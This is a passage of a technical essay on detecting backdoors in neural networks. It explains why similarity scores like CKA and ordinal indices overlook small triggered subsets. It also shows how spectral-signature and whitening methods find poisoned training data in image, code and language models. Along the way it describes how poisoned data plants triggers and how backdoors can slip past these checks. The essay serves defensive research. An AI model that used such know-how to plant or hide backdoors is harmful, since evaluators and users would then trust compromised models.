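The factor ‖μ‖²/R² measures how far the centre of the triggered group was from the centre of the whole set before the move. It is zero if the triggered inputs are typical on average. For a single input it is about 1, because the group mean is that input's own activation. If all the triggered inputs are stop signs, it is above zero, since stop signs probably cluster together in the trusted network.

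The participation ratio ranges from 1 to the number of neurons. The limit increases with the square root of this ratio.

The finite-distance formula for CKA gives the same limit. It assumed that μ = 0. Without that assumption, the cross-covariance between the networks is Σ + cε·μvᵀ instead of Σ. When c is very large, the squared norm of this matrix is approximately c²ε²‖μ‖², while the second network's own covariance has a norm of approximately b = c²ε(1−ε). The factor c² cancels and leaves

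CKA → ε²‖μ‖² / (‖Σ‖ · ε(1−ε)) = ε/(1−ε) × ‖μ‖²/‖Σ‖

‖Σ‖ equals R² divided by the square root of the participation ratio, which gives the theorem. When μ = 0, the limit is zero, as is the limit of the simpler formula ‖Σ‖/‖Σ + b·vvᵀ‖ as b grows.

### How far one input has to move

In the running example, with 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of about 100, the theorem gives a limit of 1/9,999 × 1 × 10, or about 0.001, for one displaced input. The objection is therefore correct in principle, but the finite-distance formula shows how far the input must move to approach that limit.

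| Displacement of one input in 10,000 | Linear CKA | Mean CCA | RSA (Pearson, squared distances) | RSA (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 typical norm | 0.999999 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.9996 |
| 10 typical norms | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.20 | 0.9996 |
| 42 typical norms | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 0.9996 |
| 100 typical norms | 0.10 | 0.990 | below 0.01 | 0.9996 |

CKA falls to 0.5 when b reaches about 17.3, which requires a displacement of about 42 typical norms if only one input is triggered. The required displacement is inversely proportional to the square root of the triggered share, so it is 13 typical norms at a share of 0.1%, 4.2 at 1% and 1.4 at 10%. In a comparison set of a million inputs, a single triggered input would have to move by more than 400 typical norms.

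The displacements measured in backdoored speech and language models ranged from about 0.1 to 2 times the typical activation norm. If these are representative, an evaluator cannot rely on CKA's sensitivity to outliers to reveal a few triggered inputs. A network that displaced the activations of triggered inputs by 42 times the typical norm would also be easy to catch without CKA, by looking for the largest activation norms.

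RSA with Pearson correlation and squared distances falls at a much smaller displacement than CKA does, because one displaced input changes its distance to all 9,999 others and squaring exaggerates each change. The Spearman score hardly changes, because a displacement of one typical norm already puts the input's pairs near the top of the distance ranking.

### Experiments with displaced subsets

To test their theorem, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a unit cube in 1,000 dimensions and another 10,000 from a second cube whose centre lay 1.1 units away, so a flat boundary separated the two sets. Then they moved the second cube in a random direction without changing anything inside it. Linear CKA between the original and the altered set quickly fell below 0.2.

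The numbers agree with the formula. The points have a typical norm of about 9.1 and a participation ratio of about 987. With half the points moving, the finite-distance formula (including the term for μ) reaches 0.2 at a displacement of roughly 11 units, or 1.2 typical norms, and the theorem gives a limit of 0.11. This small displacement is enough because it applies to half the comparison set, far more inputs than any rare trigger would affect. Moving a single input the same distance would have almost no visible effect on the score.

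Their second experiment used a nine-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They took the activations of the last layer before the output for 10,000 training images and fitted a linear classifier that labelled about 91% of the images correctly. They then shifted the activations for one whole class in a direction that kept them on the correct side of every boundary. CKA quickly dropped towards zero, although the same linear classifier labelled more than 90% of the images correctly both before and after the shift. Moving a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but only at what the paper calls relatively high distances.

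The team added these shifts by hand, and they acknowledge that some of the transformations they studied may not arise in many applications. In a further experiment, the shift arose without anyone specifying it. They retrained a CIFAR-10 network to keep its original outputs while making the CKA between all its layers as high as possible. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5%. A plot of the last hidden layer showed that a noticeable group of images from a single class had moved away from the rest. Displacing a subset is therefore an easy way to control CKA, and in this case it *raised* the score.

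### When both networks displace the same inputs

A displaced subset raises CKA when both representations displace it. Suppose two networks are completely unrelated on ordinary inputs, but each sends the same few inputs a distance c along some direction of its own. Only the displaced inputs then contribute to the cross-covariance, and

CKA = b² / (tr(Σ²) + 2bλ + b²)

In the running example, one shared outlier at 42 times the typical norm gives a CKA of 0.75 between networks that have nothing else in common. At 100 times the typical norm, the CKA is 0.99.

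Something like this happens in large image classifiers. Researchers often compute CKA between every pair of layers in a network. In very deep or wide networks, they found long runs of layers with nearly identical scores, which they called the block structure. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced these blocks to a small group of images, the "dominant datapoints". In the affected layers, most images had small projections onto the first principal component (the direction of greatest variance), but some had projections orders of magnitude above the median.

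The dominant images shared a background colour, which was blue in one training run of a 164-layer network and white in another run of the same architecture. When the researchers filled a whole image with the shade of blue from one photograph, it activated the first network even more strongly than the photograph did.

Removing the 10% most dominant images from the comparison set eliminated the block structure in all three runs examined. In one run, removing 1% was enough, so that 1% had determined the CKA between many layers. Dominant images also produced low scores between networks that performed about equally well. Two networks trained from different random starting weights had different dominant images, so their blocks looked very dissimilar.

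Shared outliers matter for backdoors because they hide other changes. In the running example, CKA was 0.743 when 10% of the inputs had the trigger and moved by one typical norm. Adding a single ordinary input that both networks place 100 typical norms from the centre increases tr(Σ²) from 100 to about 10,100. CKA then rises to 0.996, even though the triggered inputs move as far as before.

### Very large activations in language models

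Extreme activations are normal in language models. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one activation vector per token. If an evaluator makes each token a row of the representation matrix, a few tokens with extreme activations in each text can dominate the score.

The first token usually has the unusually long activation vector. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the length of this vector grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers of several models. The paper also proves that one such vector is enough to make a single direction dominate the matrix of a text's activations. If the first of 128 tokens has a vector 1,000 times as long as each of the others, then by the paper's bound at least 99.98% of the total squared length lies along one direction.

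They also checked that this is the cause and not just a correlate by deleting one first-layer component's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. The vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the collapse onto one direction did not occur.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds the effect at the first position in nearly all the models it examines, regardless of which token is there. Full stops and newlines can also cause it. These activations therefore carry little information about the text, and a model and its backdoored copy would probably share them.

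Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how massive activations affect variance in ten models. In the middle layers, the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. They were studying sparse autoencoders, but the result also applies to CKA. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when one component explains nearly all the variance in both representations, CKA reduces to the squared cosine between the two first components, and nothing else in the layer affects the score.

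For example, suppose one shared component holds 97% of the variance and the other 3% has the structure of the running example. Suppose also that 10% of the rows have the trigger, which moves them by the typical norm of that remaining 3%. Including the shared component raises CKA from 0.743 to 0.999996, which hides the displacement.

Measurements from a smaller model, Pythia-160M, support the idea that share and distance jointly determine the size of the dominant component. Delisle and Tan report that this component accounted for 88% of the variance in texts of 128 tokens, 67% in texts of 512 and 33% in texts of 2,049. The ratio of its variance to the remaining variance was about 7.1, 2.0 and 0.5, respectively. The ratio fell by a factor of roughly four each time the length quadrupled, as one would expect if every text contains the same number of extreme tokens, so that their share falls as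 texts get longer.

*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a direct example of the effect on CKA. It describes training a small language model to imitate a larger one. Before any training, CKA between the two models' middle layers was already 0.99, even though the small model scored 24.5 on a set of competition mathematics problems and the large one scored 82.9. The team found that a few neurons with extremely large activations dominated the raw CKA scores.

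The high score may be correct for the middle layers, since two models can represent text similarly and still use those representations differently later. Another result from the same study suggests that similarity on this scale has little to do with behaviour. When the team trained the small model to match the larger one's activations, the similarity measure used in training (cosine, not CKA) rose from 0.97 to 0.98 while the mathematics score fell by about 35 points. Masking the extreme neurons in the training objective didn't prevent the drop, so those neurons were not the only cause.

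Evaluators can try to remove the extreme activations before computing a score. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) drops the five neurons with the highest variance from both matrices. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averages over every token in each text except the first, because including it had given almost any two words a cosine similarity of about 1.000. CKA's centring would subtract a first-token vector that is constant across texts, but if the texts differ in length, the first token's weight in the average varies, and centring doesn't remove that variation.

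No single fix works for every model. Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first position cut the dominant component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Small displacements that matter

By contrast, some changes affect what a network can do but hardly move its activations. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) gives a general reason why CKA overlooks them. It adds a small perturbation to one representation and expands CKA in powers of the perturbation's size. The first-order terms in the numerator and denominator cancel, so a perturbation half as large has at most about a quarter of the effect on CKA.

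Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much useful information can be removed from a representation without CKA detecting the change. They took the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the lowest-variance component. After each deletion, they compared the altered representation with the original. They counted the difference as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two BERT models trained from different random starting weights.

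By that standard, CKA detected nothing until 97% of the components were gone, leaving about 23 of 768. By then, a simple classifier trained to predict a sentence's sentiment from the layer had fallen from 80% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. PWCCA passed its own threshold when 55% of the components were gone and accuracy was still 75%. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, passed its threshold when 85% were gone and accuracy was 70%.

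PWCCA's better result does not make it the better index overall. In a companion test by the same researchers, it scored the seventh layers of two differently initialised networks as less similar than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. An index that gives more weight to small directions is also more sensitive to harmless variation between networks.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* provides strong evidence that a network can rely on directions of low variance. In its simplest experiment, a small network learned to report two facts about a list of 32 binary inputs: the value of a single input, and whether the sum of four others was odd. It reported both perfectly, and each fact had its own output, so the two were equally important to the task. Even so, the easy fact, the single input's value, accounted for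 far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. With only the top two principal components kept, the network still got the easy fact right every time, but its accuracy on the hard one was no better than chance until at least four were kept.

A feature present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than an equally difficult feature present in 50%, even though accuracy was again perfect for both. Part of this gap follows from the frequencies alone. If both features displace activations by the same distance, their variances are proportional to 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.5, so the rare one has a little over a third of the variance of the common one. The researchers also suggest that rare features are learned later because they receive fewer training updates.

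This bias produced the misleading RSA scores mentioned earlier. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums could score as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. The networks were small and the tasks artificial, and the researchers report that the bias can shrink or even reverse with a different architecture or training method. Still, the result shows that variance is not a reliable measure of importance, and a trigger is rarer than any feature in the study but determines the network's output when it appears.

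### Influence functions

A statistic's influence function measures how strongly the statistic depends on rare observations. Its value for a given observation is the change in the statistic when a tiny share ε of that observation is added to the data, divided by ε, in the limit as ε goes to zero. If the influence function has no upper limit, the statistic has unbounded influence, and a sufficiently extreme observation can change it a great deal even when that observation is very rare.

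For linear CKA between two networks that agree on everything else, the influence of an input that the second network displaces by c along v is

−c²λ / tr(Σ²)

where λ is again the clean variance along v. Unless λ is exactly zero, this grows with the square of the displacement and has no limit. In the running example it is −0.01 at one typical norm, so a triggered share of 0.1% would lower CKA by only 0.00001 to first order. The actual loss is several times larger because of the second-order term b², but still below 0.0001.

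CKA can also measure similarity between inputs with something other than the inner product. The most common alternative is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²), where the bandwidth σ determines which distances count as large. Its values lie between 0 and 1, so an input's similarity to the others cannot fall below zero, however far the input moves.

The Gaussian kernel is equivalent to an inner product in an implicit space where two inputs are never more than √2 apart. The formula for the influence function still holds there, but c cannot exceed √2, so the influence is bounded. In the running example, with σ set to the median distance, moving one of the 10,000 inputs infinitely far away leaves Gaussian CKA at about 0.9999, while linear CKA would fall to about 0.001.

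Limiting each point's influence protects the score only against small subsets. In the experiment with two cubes, where half the points moved, Gaussian CKA with σ at the median distance also dropped below 0.2. With σ at a fifth of the median distance, the score did not change, but Davari and colleagues consider such a narrow kernel much less informative because it captures only very local and possibly trivial relationships. Nguyen and colleagues found that dominant images affected every kernel they tried, although the linear kernel produced the strongest blocks.

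### Ordinal indices and a guaranteed limit on detection

Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) go further in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* and discard the size of distances altogether. Their triplet similarity index (TSI) is based on whether the first of three inputs is closer to the second or to the third. The score is the share of all such triplets for which the two networks give the same result. The quadruplet similarity index (QSI) is based instead on which of two separate pairs of inputs is closer together. Two independent representations have a TSI of about 0.5 if ties are rare.

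Lemma 2 of the paper bounds the effect of any change to a subset. Let U be the inputs that stay unchanged, out of N in total, and let S(U) be the score computed on U alone. The score for the whole set then satisfies

κ·S(U) ≤ S(whole set) ≤ κ·S(U) + (1 − κ)

where κ is the share of comparisons that involve only unchanged inputs. For TSI,

κ = |U|(|U|−1)(|U|−2) / (N(N−1)(N−2)) ≈ (1−ε)³

and for QSI it is about (1−ε)⁴. The proof only has to count comparisons. Those within U come out as before, and the worst that can happen is that all the others change.

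With 10 triggered inputs among 10,000, κ is 0.997 for TSI. The backdoor can therefore change the score by at most about 0.003, or 0.004 for QSI, regardless of how far the triggered activations move or how they are rearranged. In the running example, the drop in TSI would be smaller, about 0.001, because when a triggered input moves away from the others, the result of the comparison changes mainly in triplets where it used to be the closer of the two inputs being compared. These are about a third of the triplets that include it.

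Soares and colleagues present this bound as a guarantee of robustness, which it is for their purpose. They displaced 2% of the points in two datasets, one artificial and one taken from a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. As the displacement grew, linear CKA fell to nearly zero, while TSI stayed at about 0.94, close to its theoretical minimum. They argue that a reliable index should remain near 1 when 98% of the points are identical.

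Someone looking for a backdoor wants a score that responds to small groups of inputs. The 2% that the index is designed to disregard could be the inputs that matter, and by the lemma they can't lower the score by more than 0.06, however they are arranged. Robust covariance estimation, which limits the influence of outliers on Σ, would have the same drawback if an evaluator used it only to compute a more stable similarity score.

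In the running example, TSI is slightly more sensitive than CKA at ordinary displacements. When 0.1% of inputs are triggered and move by one typical norm, TSI falls to 0.999 and CKA to 0.9999. TSI, which is bounded, is less sensitive than CKA only when triggered inputs move very far.

Linear CKA has no such guaranteed floor, but its drop depends only on the layer's ordinary structure and on b, the squared displacement multiplied by the share of inputs displaced. Because b does not reflect what the rest of the network does with the displacement, the drop is a poor measure of whether the displacement matters. Davari and colleagues note, for example, that the next layer can ignore a shift entirely if its weights are perpendicular to v.

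Suppose the contractor's network moves 1% of the photographs by 4.2 times the typical norm along such a direction. CKA falls to 0.5, but no labels change. If the network instead moves ten stop signs by half the typical norm, across the boundary to "speed limit", their labels change but CKA is 0.999994.

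## How spectral signatures find a small subset in the same data

The activations of those ten stop signs are rows of the representation matrix, so the backdoor is in the data even though CKA hardly changes. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) shows how to find such rows with a single network and the singular value decomposition.

In the spectral signatures setting, unlike the street-sign case, the user trains the network, but the data comes from an outside source that may have added images with a trigger and a wrong label. The user therefore has any poisoned images along with the clean ones and wants to delete the poisoned ones before training the final network.

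### Scoring the images of one class

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and choose a layer, usually a late one.
2. Take all training images with one label, collect their activations hᵢ in that layer, and subtract their mean h̄.
3. Compute the top right singular vector v of the centred matrix. This is the unit direction along which the rows vary most, or equivalently the top eigenvector of their covariance.
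4. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄)·v)², its squared projection onto v.
5. Delete the images with the highest scores. The number to delete is 1.5 times an upper bound on the number of poisoned images, which the user has to guess.
6. Do the same for every other label, then retrain from new random weights on the remaining images.

Working on one class at a time helps because the attacker gives all the poisoned images the same wrong label. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, so 250 poisoned images are 0.5% of the training set but 4.8% of the class they join. Splitting by class also removes the differences between classes, which would otherwise account for much of the variance.

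The trigger alone predicts the label perfectly, so training strengthens any feature that responds to it, which should produce a direction of large variance. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence that still uses the projection onto the top singular vector, adds that poisoned inputs become more aligned with one another than with clean inputs of the same class.

### Spectral separability and Lemma 3.1

Tran and colleagues define the case in which this works. Let D be the distribution of clean activations in a class, W the distribution of poisoned ones, and F = (1−ε)D + εW the mixture that the user sees, with mean μ_F and top eigenvector v. D and W are ε-spectrally separable if there is a threshold t > 0 such that

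Pr[|(X − μ_F)·v| > t] < ε for X drawn from D

Pr[|(X − μ_F)·v| < t] < ε for X drawn from W

Less than a fraction ε of the clean inputs have projections above the threshold, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned inputs have projections below it. Deleting the inputs with the largest projections then removes nearly all the poisoned inputs.

Lemma 3.1 gives a sufficient condition. Suppose neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Then the groups are ε-spectrally separable if their means μ_D and μ_W satisfy

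‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The proof starts from the covariance of the mixture. With Δ for the difference between the means, it is

Σ_F = (1−ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term is the variance from the gap between the two groups. If the gap is a displacement c along one direction, this variance is c²ε(1−ε), which is b in the CKA formula.

Along Δ, the mixture has a variance of at least ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖². Its variance along v is at least as large, since v is the direction of greatest variance. But the first two terms of Σ_F contribute at most σ² along v, so the gap term has to supply the rest:

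ε(1−ε)(v·Δ)² ≥ ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² − σ²

Together with the lemma's condition, this gives (v·Δ)² ≥ ⅔‖Δ‖², so v points mostly along the line between the two means. When ε is small, the factor ⅔ can be replaced by one close to ⅚, and the two groups' centres are at least 2.2σ/√ε apart along v. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share ε of either group lies more than σ/√ε from its own centre along v. The overall mean is close to the clean centre, so a threshold on the distance from it along v separates the groups. This simple argument works for ε up to about 5%, while the lemma covers any ε below one half.

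The lemma applies to infinite populations. A companion result for finite samples replaces the constant 6 with 10, and the number of inputs it requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons divided by ε.

The σ² in the condition is the largest variance in any single direction, which can be far smaller than the total variance. In the running example, σ² is 1 and the squared typical norm is 100. A displacement of 10 satisfies the lemma's condition when the triggered share is at least 6%. The method also works at much smaller shares, because the lemma's constants are deliberately loose.

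### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Tran and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with small marks, such as a single coloured pixel, an X or an L. They added 250 or 500 marked images to the 5,000 clean images of the target class, trained a residual network, and scored the activations of its second-to-last residual unit. The results for three of the target classes were:

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before removal | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Same test images, network trained on clean data |
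|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The last column shows how often a network without a backdoor makes the same mistake. In all eight attacks in the paper's main results, retraining brought the attack's success rate to within one percentage point of that baseline. Removal was least complete where the backdoor was weakest, as in the first row.

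With a bound of 250, the procedure deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of those 3,750 images are clean. Accuracy on clean test images stayed between 92% and 93%.

Poisoning barely changed the length of the class's mean activation vector but substantially raised the top singular value. Adding poisoned plane images to the bird class changed the mean's length from 78.75 to 78.86, or 0.1%, and raised the top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, or 35%. For poisoned car images in the cat class, the changes were 0.3% and 85%. The mean moved by about 8% of its length, but almost perpendicular to the original vector, so its length hardly changed.

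These figures also show that the lemma is conservative. With 500 poisoned images beside 5,000 clean ones, the gap between the two groups' means is 11 times the shift of the overall mean, or about 68 for the birds and planes. The largest clean variance, the squared singular value divided by 5,000, is about 285. The lemma would require a squared gap of about 18,800, but the actual one is about 4,600. Even so, the paper's plots of 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images show the two groups clearly separated along v.

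Simpler statistics did worse. The lengths of the activation vectors overlapped substantially between clean and poisoned images, and so did their projections onto a random direction. The spectral method failed on the raw pixels, which supports the idea that training amplifies the trigger.

To test whether more variety among the clean images would hide the signal, the team merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class and poisoned it with cars. The procedure removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. When they instead labeled poisoned pets as "automobile", at most six poisoned images remained.

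### CKA and the spectral score on the same activations

If the 10,000 inputs in the running example are treated as one class and 2% of them are triggered, the 200 triggered inputs add b = 100 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.96 to the variance along the trigger direction v. This brings the total along v to 1.97, compared with 1 along each of the other 100 directions.

In the CKA formula, the added term is (0.04 + 3.84)/100, which gives a score of 0.981. Two separately trained networks often score lower than that even when neither has a backdoor.

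For the spectral method, v is now the top eigenvector. The centred projections onto v cluster around −0.2 for clean inputs and 9.8 for triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. The scores are the squares of these projections, about 0.05 for a clean input and 96 for a triggered one. In a random sample of this size, the estimated direction would deviate from v by about eight degrees, but that adds only about 0.15 to the spread of the projections. Deleting the 300 inputs with the highest scores removes all 200 triggered inputs and 100 clean ones.

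Both calculations use the same covariance matrix. CKA adds up the squared variances over all directions, and the trigger raises that sum from 100 to 103.9. The spectral method uses only the direction with the largest variance, which is the trigger direction v, with nearly twice the variance of any other. With another 900 directions of variance 1, CKA would be 0.998, but v would still be the top eigenvector.

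The spectral method also gives each input its own score, so the evaluator can open the 300 highest-scoring photographs and look for what they have in common. A CKA of 0.981 doesn't identify which inputs moved, and it could result from 200 inputs moving a long way or all 10,000 moving slightly.

In one respect, triggered inputs are easier to detect in the running example than in real data. Normally distributed points in 100 dimensions all lie at nearly the same distance from their centre. The lengths of the activation vectors alone would therefore separate most of the triggered inputs in the example, although they did not in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

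### When the trigger direction is not the largest

The spectral method stops working quite suddenly as the triggered share falls. In the running example, v ties with the other directions at a share of 1%, and at 0.1% it has the lowest variance of all 101:

| Triggered share | Linear CKA | Variance along v | Rank of v | Variance along v after whitening by the true clean covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
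| 0.1% | 0.9999 | 0.11 | last | 11 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 1.00 | tied | 100 |
| 2% | 0.981 | 1.97 | first | 197 |
| 5% | 0.903 | 4.76 | first | 476 |

At 0.1%, the top eigenvector is a direction of ordinary variation, so the 15 highest-scoring inputs would probably include none of the ten triggered ones.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) observed this failure on CIFAR-10 in *SPECTRE*. They added a single coloured pixel to images of trucks and labelled them as deer. With 500 poisoned images, the method of Tran and colleagues cut the attack's success rate from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250, it cut the rate only from 89.0% to 88.0%. With 125, the rate rose from 62.7% to 83.4%, because the method deleted clean images and kept the poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues had removed several attacks that used 250 poisoned images, so the number of poisoned images at which the method fails depends on the trigger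 and the classes.

Hayase and colleagues found that, in most of the attacks they tested, clean images varied much less along the direction separating them from poisoned images than along the top direction. This further supports the small λ in the running example.

The remedy is whitening, which rescales the data so that clean inputs have variance 1 in every direction. It multiplies each centred activation vector by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the clean covariance. In the running example, this divides the coordinate along v by 0.1 and leaves the other coordinates unchanged, so the displacement grows from 10 to 100. At a triggered share of 0.1%, the variance along v is 11, and v is the top eigenvector again. Even the ten stop signs that moved by half the typical norm would raise this variance to about 3.5.

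But the user doesn't know which inputs are clean, so they don't know Σ. SPECTRE estimates Σ robustly, so a small group of outliers can't change the estimate much. The user uses the estimate only to rescale the data, then scores the rescaled data with the outliers still in it.

For normally distributed data, the robust estimate has a relative error of order ε·log(1/ε) if the number of inputs is at least of order d²/ε² for d neurons. The CIFAR-10 representations had 4,096 dimensions, with only about 5,000 images per class, so SPECTRE first projects them onto their top k principal directions. The estimate becomes unreliable if k is too large, but too small a k can discard the trigger direction, as it would in the running example at 0.1% unless the projection kept all 101 directions. SPECTRE therefore tries many values of k and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score.

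That score is a compromise between two obvious measures, the squared length of a whitened vector h and its squared projection onto the top direction:

τ = hᵀQh / tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

Here S is the covariance of the whitened data, I is the identity matrix, and ‖S‖ is the largest eigenvalue of S. At α = 0 the score is the average squared coordinate, and as α grows it approaches the squared projection. The team used α = 4 throughout, which gives more weight to directions with excess variance without relying on only one.

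An ablation compared three versions of the procedure by the number of poisoned images they removed:

| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Whitening by the ordinary covariance | Whitening by the robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| Single pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| Single pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Periodic pattern | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
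| Altered images with correct labels | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

Whitening by the ordinary covariance of all the data, poison included, sets the variance to 1 in every direction, so the trigger direction can't stand out however far the triggered inputs have moved. The whitened vectors can still differ in length. For a triggered input, the trigger adds at most about (1−ε)/ε to the squared length on average. In the running example at 0.1%, this limit is 999 and clean inputs have a squared length of about 101, so length would be enough to separate the two groups. With 125 poisoned images among 5,125, the limit is 40. If k is 100, the squared lengths of clean images already vary by about 14 either way, which means many poisoned images would overlap with them. This probably explains part of the uneven middle results, although ordinary whitening was sufficient in the last row.

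SPECTRE appeared without a guarantee for the whole procedure. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, supplied one for normally distributed activations. They measure the gap between the groups in whitened units, ρ = ‖Σ^(−1/2)Δ‖. If α is now the poisoned share and ξ < 1 bounds the variance of the poisoned group relative to the clean one, the condition is

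ρ ≥ C·√(log(1/α) + ξ)

for some constant C. Filtering then cuts the poisoned share from α to the order of α^m, where a higher power m requires a larger C.

For rare triggers, the newer condition differs greatly from Lemma 3.1. At a share of 0.1%, the lemma requires a displacement of about 77 in the running example, but the actual displacement is 10. The newer condition requires a whitened gap of a few times C, and the actual gap is 100. However, the theorem assumes on the order of d²/α³ inputs, far more than anyone would have. It also requires the poisoned group to be more compact than the clean one, but in the running example both have the same spread.

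A filter that misses a few poisoned inputs may be inadequate if training never stops. Wang and colleagues simulated continuous federated learning with 3% of participants malicious. Over 12,000 rounds, the attack's success rate approached 100% under every existing defence they tried, including versions of SPECTRE. Their own defence trained a second network on the filtered data and stopped early, before the network could learn the backdoor.

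### Code models and language models

Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers, but in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested the method on CodeBERT and CodeT5, two models that write short descriptions of Python functions. The poisoned training examples contained harmless extra code or renamed variables, and taught the model to describe the function as loading safely from disk. They scored examples by their projections onto the top 1 to 50 singular vectors, deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 15%, retrained, and measured how often the attack still worked.

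At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack still succeeded 97.8% of the time on average with fewer than ten vectors, compared with 10.8% with ten or more. One would expect this if, at low poisoning rates, the trigger direction ranks below the top few directions but not far below.

At the higher poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, average attack success after the defence was between 76% and 92%, regardless of the number of vectors. This contradicts the simple theory, in which more poison should be easier to find. Le and colleagues conclude that fewer vectors work better at these rates, but the differences are only 6 and 2 percentage points, well within the reported uncertainty.

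The results were probably poor because these attacks need very little poisoned data. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time even when only 1% of the data was poisoned. If 10% is poisoned, a filter that removes nine tenths of the poison therefore still leaves enough for the backdoor to work. In one case, only 0.17% of the data left after filtering was poisoned, and the attack still worked 28% of the time. Finding most of the subset is therefore much easier than disabling the backdoor, and an evaluator who only wants to know whether a backdoor exists would need just a few clear examples.

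With a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, at a rate of 1%, increasing the number of vectors from 10 to 50 cut the success of one attack from 100% to 50% and of another from 25% to 12.5%. A third attack, which always inserted the same trigger, succeeded 100% of the time either way.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GradSentry* that any method that compares examples with one another can fail when poisoned examples are too sparse to form a recognisable group. *GradSentry* scores each fine-tuning example separately. It computes how training on that example would change the model's output layer, then measures how evenly the change spreads over its singular directions. The change tends to spread more evenly for poisoned examples, perhaps because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger from them.

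On Llama-2-7B, with 10% of the examples poisoned, GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. It also flagged many clean examples, and on one dataset, WebQA, these were a little under half of the examples it flagged. The method needs the training data's output for each input, so it can't check prompts that come without an answer.

The assumption that triggered inputs are outliers can also fail in language models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reported that in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the representations of triggered harmful requests shifted towards those of harmless ones. The shift was not visible in layer 1 but was clear by layers 11 and 21.

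Suppose we vary the running example so that half of the inputs are harmful requests at −5 along some direction and half are harmless ones at +5. A trigger moves 2% of all inputs, all of them harmful, from −5 to +5. The displacement is 10, as before, but the variance along the direction falls slightly, from 25 to 24.96. After centring, the triggered inputs have a squared projection of about 23 and the remaining harmful requests about 27. The spectral method would pick the right direction but give the triggered inputs some of the lowest scores.

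The same method would work if applied to the harmful requests alone. Triggered requests make up 4% of that group and lie 10 units from the rest, which adds a variance of 3.84 along the direction that separates them. If the other directions have variance 1, this direction has the largest variance, and the triggered requests get by far the highest scores. Someone first has to sort the requests by what they ask for, not by how the model represents them, much as class labels sort the images in CIFAR-10.

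### The separability assumption

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data, so no method can recognise one without assuming something about the data or the attack. To illustrate this, they pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these photographs tended to classify images containing hats as cats. In another example, with unmodified training data, adding a tennis ball to a photograph made a network label it "tennis ball".

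Spectral methods assume that triggered and clean inputs are separable in the network's activations. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten attacks on image classifiers and found that some poisoned data hardly separates from clean data there. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, meaning that adding one more example with the trigger changes the model's output on similar examples more than adding one with any other feature would. The advantage is that an attack that violates this assumption must use a trigger weaker than some feature already in the data.

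High spectral scores identify a small group of inputs that the network represents in a distinctive way. The group might be ordinary images, such as cats in hats, rather than images with a backdoor trigger, so someone still has to look at the inputs and decide whether their common feature should determine the output.

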